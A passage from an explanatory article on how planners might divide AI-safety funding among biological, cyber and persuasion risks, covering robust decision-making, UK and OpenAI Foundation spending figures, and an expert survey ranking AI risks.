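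That improvement depends on including the last future, the surge in persuasion. If the planner removes it from the list, the original split's worst result is 94%, and that split becomes the better plan again. Robust decision-making still requires judgement about what could happen, but it helps planners see which judgement matters. Here, two officials who disagree about the budget would do better to argue about whether persuasion could become five times as important than about the exact weight of cyber.

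Robust decision-making also differs from simply preparing for the worst. Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, suggests a minimax rule for protecting targets when nobody knows what terrorists intend, which keeps the worst outcome as mild as possible. A planner following such a rule looks only at the last row of the table. With robust decision-making, the planner can also see how much worse a plan does in the other rows, and might reasonably decide that six points of extra protection against an unlikely surge aren't worth the loss elsewhere.

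### What governments and companies spend

Few organisations publish how they divide money or staff among the three domains. Britain has provided some of the clearest recent figures. On 24 October 2026 the government set out around £600 million of funding, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI (Collins, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the itemised total at £621 million, two-thirds of it for four security programmes.

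| Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|
| **Biology:** a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £100 million |
| **Biology:** countermeasures against pathogens | £65 million |
| **Cyber:** National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| **Cyber:** National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

The two biology items form the plan's largest single programme, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). Biology gets £165 million, against £130 million for the two cyber programmes. Funding for persuasion is harder to identify, but some may come from the plan's increase in funding for AISI, whose research areas include human influence, cyber misuse and dual-use science.

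Company contributions make the biology figure look much bigger. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the laboratory's backing at up to £300 million, but up to £200 million of that appears to be model credits offered by OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits can help scientists analyse samples but can't pay for a freezer or a technician's salary, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value.

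OpenAI's non-profit foundation funds a different set of areas. OpenAI first listed biosecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people as priorities for its resilience work. By June 2026 the list also included cyber, and the first grants came to more than $130 million, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). The company's separate programme for frontline cyber defenders is nominally much larger, at $1 billion.

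Under the allocation rule, whether a domain should get more or less money depends on how much harm the last million prevents there compared with the other domains, whatever the size of its budget. These totals don't show that. They also leave out existing spending. Britain already pays for hospitals, public health laboratories and a national cyber agency, so the new sums are additions to budgets of very different sizes.

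### How experts rank the domains

Expert rankings are an imperfect guide to how much weight each area should get. The survey by Saeri and colleagues puts cyberattacks and weapons, including biological ones, in a single category, so a planner can't use its ranking to choose between cyber and biology. Experts gave that category an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations take no new measures against AI risks.

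For persuasion, the answer depends on the category and the measure. False information, which covers AI systems that spread errors by accident, scored almost as high for severity, at 3.44, but its chance of catastrophe was lower, at 12.8%. Deliberate campaigns fall under disinformation and influence, which 22% of the experts chose as one of their three greatest concerns. Cyberattacks and weapons came first on that question, with 27%.

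Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked how dangerous each risk was, not how easily anyone could reduce it. The closest they came was a second set of ratings that assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons fell from 21% to 12%, and average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The similar drops in severity may mean that safeguards would help about as much with one risk as with another, but the survey didn't specify how much the efforts would cost, and each expert may have imagined different measures.

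A more useful survey would ask experts how much harm a given sum, such as an extra £10 million a year, would prevent in each domain. They would still disagree, but they would be estimating the quantity a planner needs to compare.
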